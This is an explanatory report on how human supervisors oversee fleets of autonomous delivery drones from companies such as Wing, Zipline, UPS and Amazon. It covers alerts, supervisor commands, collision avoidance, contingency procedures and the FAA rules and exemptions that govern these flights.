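# Remote pilot oversight of autonomous delivery drones: how it works, what the law requires and whether it can be reduced

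## What is remote supervision of a delivery drone?

A delivery drone is a small aircraft with no one on board, flown by software, that carries a parcel, a meal or medical supplies to a customer, usually over a few miles. In remote supervision, people watch these flights from a ground station, which may be far from both the shop and the customer, and can tell a drone to wait, turn back, divert or land. One person commonly supervises several drones in the air at once. The legal title for these people varies by country, so this report calls them all "supervisors". The "operator" is the company, or occasionally the individual, that runs the flights and holds the regulator's approval.

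This report explains how the monitoring works, what someone at a screen can do about a drone several miles away, what the law requires of that person, and whether operators could safely manage with fewer supervisors or none. The US requirements may soon change. Part 108, a proposed rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, was still under White House review on 3 December 2026.

### One parcel, there and back

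For example, a customer in the suburbs of Atlanta might order lunch through DoorDash, the food-delivery app, for delivery by a drone belonging to Wing, a sister company of Google. DoorDash offers drone delivery only if software confirms that the address is inside the delivery zone and the items meet size and weight limits. The customer then chooses between the drone and a courier. Kitchen staff cook and pack the food, and someone hands it over for loading.

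Software plans the flight. It picks a drone with enough charge, draws a route clear of obstacles and other planned flights, and checks the weather against the aircraft's limits. At this stage, a supervisor mostly makes decisions for the whole service, such as suspending flights over an area where a storm is building. Operators differ on whether a person must also approve each take-off.

The drone flies at up to 60 mph, according to Wing (2026). On-board software holds the course and height and corrects for gusts many times a second. A separate system of equipment and software, called detect and avoid, finds nearby aircraft and keeps the drone clear of them. Wing dates its own multi-layered version to 2024. Software also handles some breakdowns. *Inside Zipline's Autonomous System*, a podcast from Sequoia Capital, an investor in the delivery company Zipline, describes a case in which switching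 from one flight computer to another in mid-flight saved a delivery. Such a fault leaves little time to consult anyone on the ground. The supervisor's remaining role during the cruise is to intervene by ordering the drone to hold, go home, take another route or land early.

At the house, the drone hovers and lowers the package on a tether to the yard or driveway. Software controls the release, which can go wrong. In August 2026 an Amazon drone dropped a parcel into a customer's swimming pool in Richmond, Texas, as Sataua (2026) recounts in *Amazon, Uber, DoorDash, and Walmart are taking the delivery wars*. A drone that releases its package over water may still be on its route, at the right height and on time, so a supervisor's map might not show a problem. The drone then flies back, lands and recharges. Software checks whether it is fit to fly again, and a technician decides about repairs.

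The supervisor may therefore decide nothing on an uneventful trip. In January, Zipline (2026) put its median flight at three minutes. Dina (2026) reports in *Zipline nearly triples its value to $21.5bn as Walmart adds 300 sites* that the company's median order in October reached the customer 19 minutes after checkout. Most of that wait happens on the ground, while staff cook and pack the order. The flight time matters for supervision because a person who needs thirty seconds to notice a fault and choose a response uses up a sixth of a three-minute flight.

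### Four ways to be in charge of a drone

"Piloting" a drone can mean at least four activities, which differ in what happens when the person looks away.

| Way of flying | What the person does | What software does | If the person looks away |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | Steers continuously with control sticks | Steadies the aircraft | Nobody is steering |
| By waypoints | Sets the points of the route and changes them in flight | Flies from point to point | The drone carries on along the last route it received |
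| By exception | Watches a fleet and steps in when something seems wrong | Plans and flies every trip and raises alerts | Flights continue, but a fault that software misses goes unnoticed |
| Unattended | Reviews flights afterwards, if at all | Everything, including the response to faults | Nothing changes |

Large delivery services supervise by exception, meaning that a person steps in only when a flight departs from normal. The supervision ratio, written 1:N, gives the number of airborne drones one supervisor is responsible for at a time, so 1:20 means one person for twenty drones.

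A supervisor can move between these categories during a flight. For example, a supervisor who chooses a field and sends a failing drone there is briefly commanding by waypoints. However, supervisors often cannot switch to flying by hand, because many delivery systems give them no control sticks.

Supervision by exception can also come close to flight with no one watching. A supervisor who divided attention equally among 20 drones could give each one three seconds per minute, or nine seconds over a three-minute flight. In practice, supervisors rely on alerts, which are supposed to direct their attention to the drone in trouble. As the number of drones per supervisor rises, the protection a supervisor offers depends more on those alerts being right, and a fault that triggers no alert gets much the same response as it would with no supervisor.

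Under current United States rules, a drone that steers itself from take-off to landing still needs a remote pilot in command, the person who has final authority and responsibility for its flight. In July, Zipline (2026) described every one of its flights as "fully autonomous", which means that the drones steer themselves, but not necessarily that nobody is watching them.

### What changes when nobody can see the drone

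Someone flying a drone in a park keeps it in view, so they can tell which way it is drifting, whether a child has walked underneath and whether a helicopter is approaching, though they may hear the helicopter before they see it. At any useful delivery range, no one responsible for the drone can see it directly. This is called flying beyond visual line of sight, or BVLOS.

The supervisor then knows only what sensors measure and what comes back over the command and control link, the radio, cellular or satellite connection that carries commands to the drone and returns its status. The dot on the map shows the drone's own estimate of its position, slightly out of date. If that estimate is wrong by fifty metres, so is the dot, but it still looks normal. Links sometimes fail, and no one can instruct a drone that is out of contact, so someone has to decide in advance whether it will return, hold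 or land. This planned automatic response is called a contingency procedure, and designing good ones replaces much of the quick thinking that pilots used to do.

The task therefore shifts from handling an aircraft towards judging information about it. The supervisor needs what specialists in human performance call situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. A pilot who can see the drone perceives most of what is happening without effort, but a remote supervisor has to work it out from a display, quite possibly for a drone that needed no attention a moment earlier.

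Supervising drones on a screen instead of by eye also removes a limit on how many one person can oversee. No one can watch twenty drones over different suburbs directly, but one screen can show them all, which makes the fleet supervisor's job possible. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the United States aviation regulator, is enthusiastic about replacing eyesight with electronics. Its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) argues that aviation should stop relying on "looking out of plexiglass windows" to prevent collisions and should give all aircraft electronic awareness of one another. This is a reasonable way to avoid a helicopter, but the drone needs another sensor to detect a child below it.

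### Why aviation law looks for a pilot

Aviation law developed around a pilot in the cockpit, for good reasons. An aircraft in trouble cannot stop and wait for instructions, so someone on board needs final authority, and giving it to one person prevents disputes over the controls. Having one pilot in charge also gives the regulator an individual to train, license and hold accountable, and means that the person making the decisions shares the physical risk if they are wrong.

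Only some of these reasons fully apply to a delivery drone. The supervisor is not on the spot and will not be in the crash. Training and licensing still make sense, but it is harder to justify holding the supervisor accountable when software chose the route, the speed and the moment of release, and nineteen other drones were in the air. One may still want a person to have the last word, and most aviation law is still based on having one. But that person used to control the flight as well, whereas a drone supervisor has authority over it without actually controlling it.

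In its strategy, the FAA describes automation as a way to "reduce reliance on individual decisions and actions", with formal safety management inside companies playing a larger role. The FAA expects things to move in this direction, but the strategy does not change anyone's current duties.

### How large the services are

Zipline began by flying blood in Rwanda in 2016. By 14 July 2026 it had made more than 2.5 million commercial deliveries and was making about one every 20 seconds, with roughly 70% of its flights in the United States. Dina puts deliveries in the Dallas-Fort Worth area alone at more than one million between January and early November. Zipline had added only about half a million worldwide between late January and mid-July, so the Dallas figure can be right only if the pace rose sharply in the second half of the year.

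Wing reported "well over one million" deliveries on 8 June 2026. In January, Wing (2026) set out a plan with the retailer Walmart for more than 270 sites in 2027, within reach of 40 million people. Amazon's service, Prime Air, is smaller for now. According to Sataua, it flew from 11 locations in August and had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages since the start of the year. Amazon planned to reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of December. Across all delivery methods, Amazon delivers close to 20 million packages a day in the United States.

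These totals can't be added together to give the size of the industry, because retailers and drone companies count the same parcels. For example, Wing and Zipline could also count many of the million drone deliveries that Walmart (2026) celebrated reaching on 29 May. Walmart's figures still show the trend, with 40% of the first million deliveries made in a single quarter and the total approaching two million by August.

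Two other services are useful comparisons because they have different regulators. Manna, an Irish company, started in 2020 by delivering prescriptions and food to isolated residents of the village of Moneygall. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery platform, delivers meals by drone in cities.

### Why operators want one person to watch many drones

Zipline's case for drones is partly a case about labour. It estimates that Americans already order 5.5 billion instant deliveries a year and projects 55 billion if the demand it sees around Dallas appeared nationwide. "We don't have enough people to make that many deliveries," the company told Sataua. The projection extrapolates from one promising market and deserves some suspicion. The reasoning about labour is sound all the same, and it applies to supervisors as much as to couriers. A drone that needs its own pilot replaces a driver with a pilot.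 (Not quite one for one: at six minutes for a round trip, a pilot tied to a single drone could complete ten deliveries an hour, which no courier in a car will match.)

Supervision costs less per delivery when each person watches more drones. If a supervisor costs the operator *w* dollars an hour, each delivery keeps a drone in the air for *t* hours, and one person watches *N* drones, then supervision costs *wt/N* per delivery. If, for illustration, *w* is $40 and *t* is a tenth of an hour, supervision costs $4.00 per delivery with one drone per person. That is a third of Zipline's total cost per delivery, which Sequoia Capital says has fallen from $300 to $12. Supervision costs 40 cents per delivery with 10 drones per person, 20 cents with 20, and 10 cents with 40. The true gap between one drone and the larger numbers is wider, because a pilot with one drone is also paid while waiting for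 the next order.

Almost all of the saving per parcel therefore comes from the first step away from one pilot per drone. Going from 1:20 to 1:40 saves ten cents per parcel, so a small service probably has little reason to push the ratio further.

That stops being true at the volumes these companies are aiming for. Zipline and Uber, which has invested in Zipline, aim to make one million drone deliveries a day by 2029. On the same six-minute assumption, about 4,200 drones would be in the air at any moment on average, and many more at dinner time. One pilot per drone would require about 4,200 pilots on duty around the clock, not counting cover for breaks and days off. With one pilot for every 20 drones, the number falls to about 210, and with one for every 40, to about 105. The dime per parcel would add up to $36.5 million a year.

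## How is a fleet of delivery drones monitored in flight?

Whether one person can supervise forty drones depends mostly on how much checking the equipment does before anything reaches that person's screen. A sensor on the drone takes a reading, on-board software compares it with the expected value, and a radio link carries the result to the ground. Fleet software there picks out the fault from the readings of all the other drones and alerts the supervisor, whose order goes back over the same link. Every stage takes time, and a fault can be missed at any of them.

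### From the sensor to the alert

Checks on a drone begin before take-off and continue in the air. According to X, the research laboratory where Wing began, Wing's planning software signals that a route is clear, but software on the aircraft also tests the aircraft's systems and can stop it from taking off. FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries* reports that Zipline's drones go through more than 500 checks before a flight. Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver* describes the company's in-flight checks as constant. On a typical drone, in-flight checks cover motor speed, battery voltage and position, among other things.

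Detecting a fault helps only if the drone has a backup to switch to. Raju (2026), in *Wing Drone Delivery*, a presentation to a regional meeting of the United Nations aviation agency, lists multiple batteries, motors and navigation systems on Wing's aircraft. Amazon's engineers deliberately caused failures in tests of their MK30 drone to confirm that it would switch to its secondary flight controls in mid-air, according to Mass Market Retailers' *Amazon's MK30 drone ready for liftoff following safety tests*. The same article reports that dust around Phoenix occasionally interfered with the drones' altitude sensors, though it caused no safety incidents. A dusty sensor can be harder to detect than a dead one, whose readings stop, because it may keep supplying a plausible but wrong height that software can catch only by comparing it with another measurement.

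In some emergencies, the drone responds automatically, without a decision from the supervisor. UPS Flight Forward, the drone arm of the parcel company, flies the M2, a quadcopter made by the Californian company Matternet. On-board software detects when the M2 can no longer fly safely and releases a parachute, according to UPS's application for the FAA's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023), a conditional permission to depart from a rule. The parachute system has its own battery, which also keeps status reports going to the supervisor after the main power fails.

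Most messages on the command and control link can be small. *Flying Robots for Safe and Efficient Parcel Delivery Within the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Patchou, Sliwa and Wietfeld, 2021) gives a target delay of 50 milliseconds for drone commands in general and 500 milliseconds for drone delivery. According to the paper, a new waypoint takes only a few bytes, whereas flying a drone by hand over the link requires guaranteed speed and reliability. This probably helps explain why delivery companies send short orders, such as "hold" or "land", and leave the steering to onboard software.

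The ground end of the link also needs protection, because a broken cable at the operations centre could cut off every drone at once, while a broken radio cuts off only one. For its remote operations centre in Kentucky, from which pilots would supervise drones in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio, UPS planned a fibre connection with cable broadband as the first backup and a cellular connection as the second. Titan Protection, a Kansas security company that flies drones, has spent over $1 million on generators for the same reason, its president told Aerospace America.

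Fleet software determines which events trigger an alert to a person. The FAA sets a minimum list in its waivers, which work much like exemptions. Its *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Wing requires audible or visual alerts for degraded performance, a lost link, an intruding aircraft and a drone that has left its permitted area. This waiver does not cover paid deliveries beyond visual line of sight.

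UPS's planned alerts for nearby aircraft, which use a ground radar, are a good example of preparing pilots before they have to act. An aircraft first appears on the display as a blue icon, which turns white if the aircraft is heading towards the zone where alerts begin. Inside that zone, the icon turns yellow and the pilot hears "caution, caution" if the aircraft should still pass at a safe distance. If it is on course to come too close, the icon turns red and the pilot hears "warning, warning" and must move the drone. The FAA doesn't allow the display to rely on colour alone if any of the operator's pilots has a medical certificate with a colour-vision limitation.

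### What the supervisor sees

Wing's pilots work in an office and have no joysticks. Most people picture a drone operator outdoors with a pair of them, says Blanks, who runs Wing's flight operations, in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*. The pilots have no view through the drones' cameras. The drones appear as positions on a map, Gizmodo reports. Blanks told DT Next, an Indian news outlet, that the pilots watch the aircraft complete their missions, monitor weather, other air traffic and the health of the system, and respond to alerts.

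Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) describe the workstation more fully in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*. They recreated it at a Wing training site for an experiment on pilots' workload. The workstation has two monitors. The left one shows Wing's delivery software, with a map of the drones in flight and a menu that opens a card of details for each. Most of the right one shows nearby crewed aircraft, using ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their identity and position to receivers in the area. A strip down the side shows text messages.

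For the experiment, the researchers replaced Wing's live weather tools with a standard airport weather report in the top left corner of the screen. When the wind at Dallas-Fort Worth rose from 12 knots to 22, the text changed from "16012KT" to "17022KT". The first three digits are the wind's direction and the next two are its speed. A trained pilot can read this easily, but the change doesn't stand out on the screen.

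Nearly three quarters of the pilots' interactions were with the traffic display, mostly to look up crewed aircraft. In this arrangement, pilots pay more attention to other operators' aircraft than to Wing's.

The FAA's waiver for Wing also requires the control station to show, in real time, each drone's altitude, position, direction, ground speed, distance from the station, battery condition, and the strength of its link and navigation signals. The list includes nothing about what is beneath the drone, such as whether people are gathered there.

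### What the supervisor can order

Wing's pilots have two main controls, one for the whole service and one for a single aircraft. They can pause the service, which stops new departures and holds customers' orders in a queue, but drones already in the air finish their deliveries, fly back and land. By Raju's figures, Wing's drones cruise at 104 km/h and deliver up to 10 km away, so one that left for the edge of the delivery area just before a pause would spend eleven and a half minutes cruising there and back, plus the time for the drop.

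The control for a single aircraft is "land now", which the FAA defines as an immediate landing to leave the airspace, either on command or automatically. Wing's earlier FAA *Certificate of Waiver*, which the 2025 version replaced, required the pilot to confirm before flying that this function worked on every drone. Landing immediately gets a drone out of a helicopter's way quickly, but over a suburb the place directly below may be a road.

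UPS's pilots have slightly more commands for the M2: hold, reverse course, resume and emergency land. They can also use "safety zones", alternative landing places that planners choose along each route. They can't redraw the route because UPS locks it before the flight.

These limited menus suit a supervisor who has final authority over an aircraft but has been looking at nineteen others. That supervisor has little basis for steering the twentieth drone, and each command on the menu starts a manoeuvre that engineers have already tested. Wing's 2025 waiver permits manual flight "as necessary", but the proposed Part 108 would restrict it.

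### Keeping drones away from one another

Two drones on crossing routes could collide even if both are working properly. The main protection is strategic deconfliction, which means comparing planned flights before take-off so that drones don't need the same airspace at the same time. An operator's software describes each flight as a chain of airspace blocks, each with a start and end time, and shares this plan with other operators' software. If a block overlaps in space and time with one already reserved for another drone, the planner changes the route or delays the departure.

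A company keeps its own drones apart through ordinary route planning. Amazon's software assigns, deconflicts and routes every flight automatically, according to an environmental assessment that the FAA published for a proposed site in the Tampa area. Companies that share airspace need a common standard for exchanging flight plans. Raju reports that Wing and other US operators have had FAA approval to share airspace in this way since 2024, with six delivery companies active or planned around Dallas and 16 participants nationwide. The services that exchange the plans are called UAS traffic management, or UTM. Companies run them under FAA oversight, so air traffic controllers do not approve individual flights. In its *Drone Integration BVLOS Concept of Operations* (2025), the FAA foresees a separate approval process for the firms that provide these services.

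Conformance monitoring checks during flight that each drone stays within its planned route and time window, because the plan protects a drone only while the drone follows it. If a drone waits ninety seconds over a garden for a dog to move, it may start home along the correct route at the correct height and still be out of conformance, because its reservation for the first block of airspace has expired and another drone could be due there. The software should then alert the drone's operator and notify other operators, whose software can plan around it.

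A geofence is a simpler and stricter check, a boundary stored in software that triggers an action when the drone crosses it. On the M2, crossing the geofence around the route sets off the parachute. A drone outside its boundary has probably lost control or its position, so bringing it down slowly may be the best remaining choice. Before each flight under the 2025 waiver, the FAA requires Wing to verify the geofence and the flight termination system, which brings a drone down if its controls fail.

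These measures rely on the same position estimate as the supervisor's map, so an undetected navigation error defeats them too. Strategic deconfliction also covers only the aircraft whose operators take part. It misses recreational camera drones and helicopters, for example, because their pilots don't file plans in this system.

### Detecting aircraft with people on board

The few crewed aircraft that fly below 500 feet include helicopters, crop-dusting planes and powered parachutes, as Wing notes in arguing for wider use of ADS-B at low altitude. Under UPS's exemption, the pilot must ensure that the drone always gives way to all crewed aircraft, although Part 108 would change the right of way in some cases. The FAA originally relied on visual observers, people standing along the route who scan at least the two miles of sky around the drone. Operators now want to use sensors instead, and they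 have chosen different types.

An ADS-B receiver is the lightest option for detecting other aircraft. The signal identifies an aircraft and gives its position, and it works at night and through cloud. Matternet's M2 carries a receiver, and the company's head of flight operations told Aerospace America that the weight of an added camera or radar would force a major redesign. However, the receiver can't detect an aircraft that has no working ADS-B transmitter.

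How much this matters depends on the place. Raju counts 10,000 square kilometres of "cooperative ADS-B airspace" around Dallas as one of Wing's advantages. The law requires most aircraft to transmit within 30 nautical miles of the busiest US airports, a circle of about that area. In farm country, a crop duster can legally fly without a transmitter. The FAA forbids Wing's drones from broadcasting ADS-B under the company's waiver, so they won't appear on a helicopter pilot's ADS-B display and must avoid the helicopter themselves.

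Zipline supplements its ADS-B equipment with microphones to detect other aircraft. Eight microphones are mounted on probes in the airflow, and a small on-board processor picks out engine sounds, according to Popular Science's *These drones can avoid midair collisions by listening for other aircraft*. The company trained the system on data that included about 15,000 planned encounters between a drone and a crewed aircraft. FreightWaves gives the detection range as up to two miles in every direction. The hard part of the engineering was dealing with the noise of air rushing past the microphones. Popular Science notes that microphones are also little use for detecting gliders or hot-air balloons, though faster aircraft tend to be louder.

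Cameras can detect a silent aircraft that has no transmitter. Axios' *More Amazon drones are coming* (2024) reports that Amazon's drones use them to scan the sky in flight, and that the company demonstrated the system to FAA inspectors with planes, helicopters and hot-air balloons. But cameras need a clear view. Zipline says in sUAS News' *Zipline* (2023) that cameras struggle to see a plane at even half the distance at which microphones can detect one, and that cloud widens the gap. Zipline is not a neutral judge of its rivals' sensors, but its point about cloud is hard to dispute.

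Sensors on the ground add no weight to the drone, but they cover only the area around them, and a radar may lose a low aircraft behind a hill or a building. In a test of ground sensors in Virginia for the FAA, a single unit worked well in rural areas but gave too many false alarms from sources on the ground in more suburban areas. This limits the appeal of using a single unit, because homes with lawns are the main market for drone delivery. Requiring several units to detect an aircraft crossing a perimeter reduced the false alarms to a very low rate.

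No single method covers every case. ADS-B and microphones may both miss a balloon that a camera would find, while in mist the camera and ADS-B receiver could miss a helicopter with a broken transmitter that the microphones would pick up. The obvious solution is to combine methods, but the main obstacle is weight. Wing's drone weighs 5.3 kg and carries about 1 kg, so each added sensor reduces the weight it can deliver.

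### A helicopter three kilometres away

Finding the other aircraft is only the first step. Suppose a helicopter at 120 knots (61.7 m/s) is flying straight towards a drone at 60 knots (30.9 m/s), which is close to Wing's cruising speed. The gap between them shrinks by about 93 metres every second.

UPS defines a safe distance, or "well clear" in aviation language, as at least 2,000 feet (610 metres) horizontally or 250 feet (76 metres) vertically. If a sensor detects the helicopter at 3 km, slightly less than the two miles a visual observer has to cover, the time before the two aircraft are 610 metres apart is

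(3,000 − 610) ÷ 92.6 ≈ 25.8 seconds.

In this example, both aircraft start at the same height, and the drone escapes by descending 76 metres at 5 metres a second, which takes 15.2 seconds. The link delay is half a second each way, which matches the target Patchou and colleagues give for delivery drones. The other times are illustrative ones that an alert, undistracted person might manage.

| Step | Supervisor gives the order (seconds) | On-board software acts alone (seconds) |
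|---|---|---|
| Link delay, there and back | 1.0 | 0 |
| Noticing the alert | 5.0 | 0 |
| Deciding and acting | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Descending 76 metres | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Total | 26.2 | 16.2 |
| Time to spare, out of 25.8 | −0.4 | 9.6 |

The supervisor's order comes just too late, though the aircraft would need another 6.6 seconds to collide. If the drone could also stop moving forward the instant the order arrived, only the helicopter would be closing the gap, and the supervisor would succeed with seven seconds to spare. But if the supervisor took fifteen seconds to notice instead of five, perhaps because another drone had just raised an alert, the order would come eight seconds too late even with the stop. The result depends on where the supervisor happened to be looking, whereas software takes about the same time on every flight.

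The detection distance matters just as much. If the helicopter is detected at 1.5 km, only 9.6 seconds remain, which is less than the descent alone requires, so neither the supervisor nor the software could preserve the full margin by descending. Microphones add a further delay because sound takes time to reach them. Noise that leaves the helicopter at 3 km reaches the drone about eight seconds later, when the helicopter is about 2.2 km away and about 18 seconds remain.

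For these reasons operators usually automate avoidance. Raju lists an automated system among Wing's US approvals. Amazon's remote pilots oversee flights, but the drone's own system does most of the avoiding of other aircraft, according to Flying's *Amazon Prime Air Secures Key FAA Drone Delivery Approval*. UPS's radar plan is an exception because it leaves the manoeuvre to the pilot. The plan can work if the radar tracks an aircraft from far enough away that most of the time the pilot needs to notice it passes during the blue and yellow stages. UPS also intended to begin with one drone per pilot, and the plan would be much harder to trust with twenty.

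Supervisors can still help drones avoid other air traffic by acting well in advance. For example, a supervisor who sees a police helicopter circling a neighbourhood can pause departures before any drone has to avoid it. The supervisor has to judge what the helicopter will probably do next, and a minute's delay does little harm.

### When the plan fails

Operators write contingency procedures for problems that are likely to recur. They differ in detail, but typical ones look like this.

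| Problem | Who or what starts the response | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | A timer on the drone | Follow a stored route to regain contact, then land at a stored site |
| Low battery | On-board software, by comparing the charge left with the charge needed | Return home, or land somewhere nearer |
| Lost satellite navigation | On-board software | Navigate by other sensors and land soon |
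| Bad weather | The supervisor, with help from forecasts and automatic limits | Pause departures and, if necessary, recall or land drones |
| Blocked delivery site | On-board sensors, if the drone has suitable ones | Wait, then carry the parcel home |

If a drone flying under Wing's 2025 waiver loses its link, it first follows a predetermined route to re-establish contact. If that fails, it follows the lost-link procedure in Wing's application. It must stay inside its approved area when returning home. When the M2's main flight computer fails and breaks the link, the drone waits for a set period, then flies to the nearest safety zone and lands. The supervisor must work out what has failed. If the fault is in the control software and not on the drone, a UPS pilot can transfer the aircraft to a backup control station.

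The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, raised a good objection to UPS's plan. The ground radar feeds a pilot's screen, so a drone that loses its link can no longer avoid the aircraft the radar detects. The FAA responded by requiring an assessment of the communications service, including an analysis of the lost-link procedures, and noted that other aircraft are rare at the drones' low altitude. The pilot must also tell air traffic control immediately if a drone flies away. These conditions make a dangerous encounter less likely, but a disconnected drone still can't avoid one without sensors and avoidance software on board, which is a strong argument for carrying them.

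Battery trouble develops more slowly, and wind is a common cause. If the 22-knot wind from the weather report above is behind a drone with an airspeed of 60 knots on the way out, the drone's ground speed is 82 knots going out and 38 coming back. The return then takes about two thirds of the cruising time. A drone that turned round at half charge would not reach home, so the software has to account for the actual wind. The FAA requires UPS to have an acceptable plan for a battery that drains faster than expected.

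Losing satellite navigation is harder to handle, because a drone without a reliable position can't simply fly home. The M2's two GPS systems protect it if one receiver breaks, but jamming would affect both. The FAA therefore requires UPS to check published warnings about GPS before each flight and to allow for tall structures that degrade the signal. ADS-B positions normally come from satellite navigation too, so interference across a wide area could disrupt the supervisor's map of drones and the map of other traffic at once.

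Decisions about weather are the ones most clearly left to a person. In uncontrolled airspace, UPS's drones need at least one mile of visibility and must stay clear of cloud, but someone still has to notice when conditions no longer meet those limits. In the simulation by Adams and colleagues, a few pilots had still not paused the service several minutes after the weather report turned bad, probably because they hadn't noticed the change. An automatic alert for a new wind reading would be an easy improvement.

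At the customer's house, the drone's sensors have to do most of the checking. Amazon's drones use cameras to check the ground for people, animals and obstacles, and the company has tested them with hazards such as moving toys. A Wing drone lowers the parcel on a tether from about 7 metres. The pilot has no camera view, so can't tell if the sensors have missed someone who has walked under the tether. If the drone cancels the drop and brings the parcel back, staff do the remaining work by hand. Wing keeps ground staff in each service area who can go to a drone and, for example, move it on its charging pad.

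## What human oversight does current United States law require?

The FAA has not finished a rule for people who supervise many drones at once. Until Part 108 or a similar rule takes effect, such a supervisor is legally a pilot, under rules that assume each pilot flies one aircraft. Delivery companies individually ask the FAA to relax those rules, and the FAA attaches conditions when it agrees. A supervisor's duties therefore come mostly from these permissions, and the limit on drones per supervisor may appear in a document that the FAA does not routinely publish.

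### One pilot, one drone, in plain sight

The FAA's rules are in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under section 91.3 of Part 91, which covers flying in general, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over how it operates. In an emergency, the pilot may break other Part 91 rules as far as the emergency requires.

Part 107, which the FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* added in 2016, covers drones weighing less than 55 pounds. Every flight must have a remote pilot in command. The current text of *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, makes this pilot responsible for the flight and gives them final authority over it. The pilot must also make sure that the drone would pose no undue hazard if it went out of control, and must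 be able to direct it well enough to keep it within the rules. Software may do all the steering as long as the pilot can still step in.

Section 107.31 requires the remote pilot to be able to see the drone throughout the flight with no aid except glasses or contact lenses, which rules out binoculars and cameras. The pilot must be able to tell by sight where the drone is, which way it is heading, what else is in the sky and whether the drone endangers anyone. A second person, called a visual observer, may do the watching, but the pilot must still be able to look up and find the drone.

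Section 107.35 bars anyone from acting as remote pilot or visual observer for "more than one unmanned aircraft at the same time", as the aviation law firm Rupprecht Law quotes it in *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*. A busy delivery service would break both rules every day.

### Why a waiver is not enough

The FAA can waive many Part 107 rules, including the one-drone limit, for an applicant who shows that the flights would still be safe. It waived the limit for Wing in 2025. Zipline's waiver also covers the limit and lets the company fly in poorer visibility and closer to clouds than Part 107 normally allows.

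The FAA can also waive the line-of-sight rule, but according to Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.205 List of regulations subject to waiver*, no waiver may allow the "carriage of property of another by aircraft for compensation or hire". A farmer could get a waiver to fly her own seed to a distant field, but a company could not get one to fly a restaurant's lunch to a paying customer, even with the same drone on the same route. The limit of one drone per pilot can be waived for paid deliveries, so one pilot could in principle fly ten paid parcels at once, but all ten drones would have to stay in sight, which makes such a waiver of little use to a business that delivers several miles away.

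The exception probably stems more from the legal definition of an air carrier than from safety. Under federal statute, a company that carries other people's goods by air for pay can be an air carrier, and air carriers need a certificate. Flights within a pilot's sight are so short and local that the FAA could reasonably treat them as something else, but a network of flights beyond sight looks much more like air cargo. The FAA can waive its own rules in Part 107, but it can't waive a requirement that Congress imposed.

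### How a drone company becomes an airline

Delivery companies therefore use Part 135, the rules for charter flights, air taxis and small cargo airlines. They need four kinds of approval.

| Approval | What it decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Air carrier certificate | Whether the company may carry other people's goods for pay | UPS Flight Forward and Zipline hold one |
| Exemption | Which rules for crewed aircraft the company may depart from, and on what conditions | UPS may use a telephone to reach air traffic control, because an aviation radio is impractical on a small drone |
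| Operations specifications | Which aircraft, places and systems the company may use | Wing needed an amendment to expand around Charlotte, North Carolina |
| Aircraft approval | Whether the drone itself is fit to fly | The M2 has a type certificate, the FAA's approval of an aircraft design |

A drone without a type certificate can fly under a separate exemption. PaxEx.Aero quotes the FAA's decision to let Amazon's MK27 carry cargo without an airworthiness certificate while the company worked towards a type certificate. Operations specifications are easier to amend than an exemption, but a large change can take time. In its *Written Re-evaluation of the 2024 Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment* (2025), the FAA considered whether Wing's amendment for the Charlotte expansion required further environmental analysis.

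Few companies had completed this process by September 2023, when the FAA counted six operators with exemptions for package delivery under Part 135.

Part 107, which limits a pilot to one drone at a time, does not apply to these air carrier flights. Part 91 does apply but has no such limit, presumably because a pilot on board can fly only one aircraft at a time. The FAA instead imposes the one-drone limit through the exemption, along with many other conditions on the people involved.

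### What UPS agreed to

The FAA's exemption for UPS of 6 September 2023 has 95 conditions, and the agency later used it as a model for other companies. These were the exemption's main terms for supervision.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Supervision ratio | 1:1, unless the FAA authorises more |
| Launch sites per pilot | One, unless the FAA authorises more |
| Certificate | A Part 107 remote pilot certificate and an FAA pilot authorisation |
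| Health | At least a third-class medical certificate |
| Training and testing | An FAA-approved programme that includes avoiding other aircraft and handling the highest ratio sought for that pilot |
| Duty limits | 14 hours a day and 50 a week, after at least 10 hours' rest, with one full day off a week |
| Visual observers | Required wherever UPS has no approved detect-and-avoid system in working order |
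| Detect and avoid | Separate FAA approval, based on test evidence |
| End date | 30 September 2025, unless the FAA replaced or withdrew the exemption sooner |

The FAA required only that remote stations be in the United States, so UPS could move its pilots to Kentucky without new relief but could not use a cheaper control room abroad. Pilots could not do a second job at the same time, and the FAA banned non-essential conversation during flights. A pilot who needed to leave the desk had to hand over to a replacement. If there was none, every drone in that pilot's area had to return to base.

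The duty limits allow long shifts. In ordinary Part 135 flying, a pilot working alone may generally fly no more than eight hours in any 24. The FAA exempted UPS from that rule and capped time on duty instead, so a drone pilot could work three 14-hour shifts in a week and still have eight duty hours left. None of the 95 conditions limited how long someone could watch a screen without a break, although a company's own manual might.

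### Replacing the people who watched the sky

The most important change in the UPS decision concerned section 91.113(b), which requires everyone operating an aircraft to keep watch, when the weather permits, to "see and avoid" other aircraft. A pilot in Kentucky can't watch the sky around a drone in Florida, so the FAA had previously granted UPS a waiver on the condition that it use visual observers at all times.

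These observers watched for other aircraft but, unlike observers under Part 107, didn't have to keep the drone in view. The FAA explained this when the Air Line Pilots Association objected that nobody would be watching the drone any more. Wing used observers the same way. In The Robot Report, Justin Shore, who works on public policy at Wing, describes "a couple of visual observers" around Dallas-Fort Worth who were "really just looking at the airspace above them".

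UPS wanted to replace its visual observers with a ground radar made by Raytheon. The FAA was concerned that a drone could collide with a crewed aircraft that nobody had spotted in time. UPS and Raytheon had tested the radar in three stages, checking first whether it could detect and track aircraft accurately, then whether it worked with the drone and the pilot's display, and finally whether the pilot's avoiding manoeuvres were effective. The second stage led them to recommend removing a "radar observer", an extra person whose job the display was meant to make unnecessary. UPS told the FAA that its electronic systems were at least as safe as a visual observer.

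The FAA accepted the idea for three main reasons. Crewed aircraft are rare below 400 feet except near airports, human observers can get tired or distracted, and the test data supported UPS's comparison.

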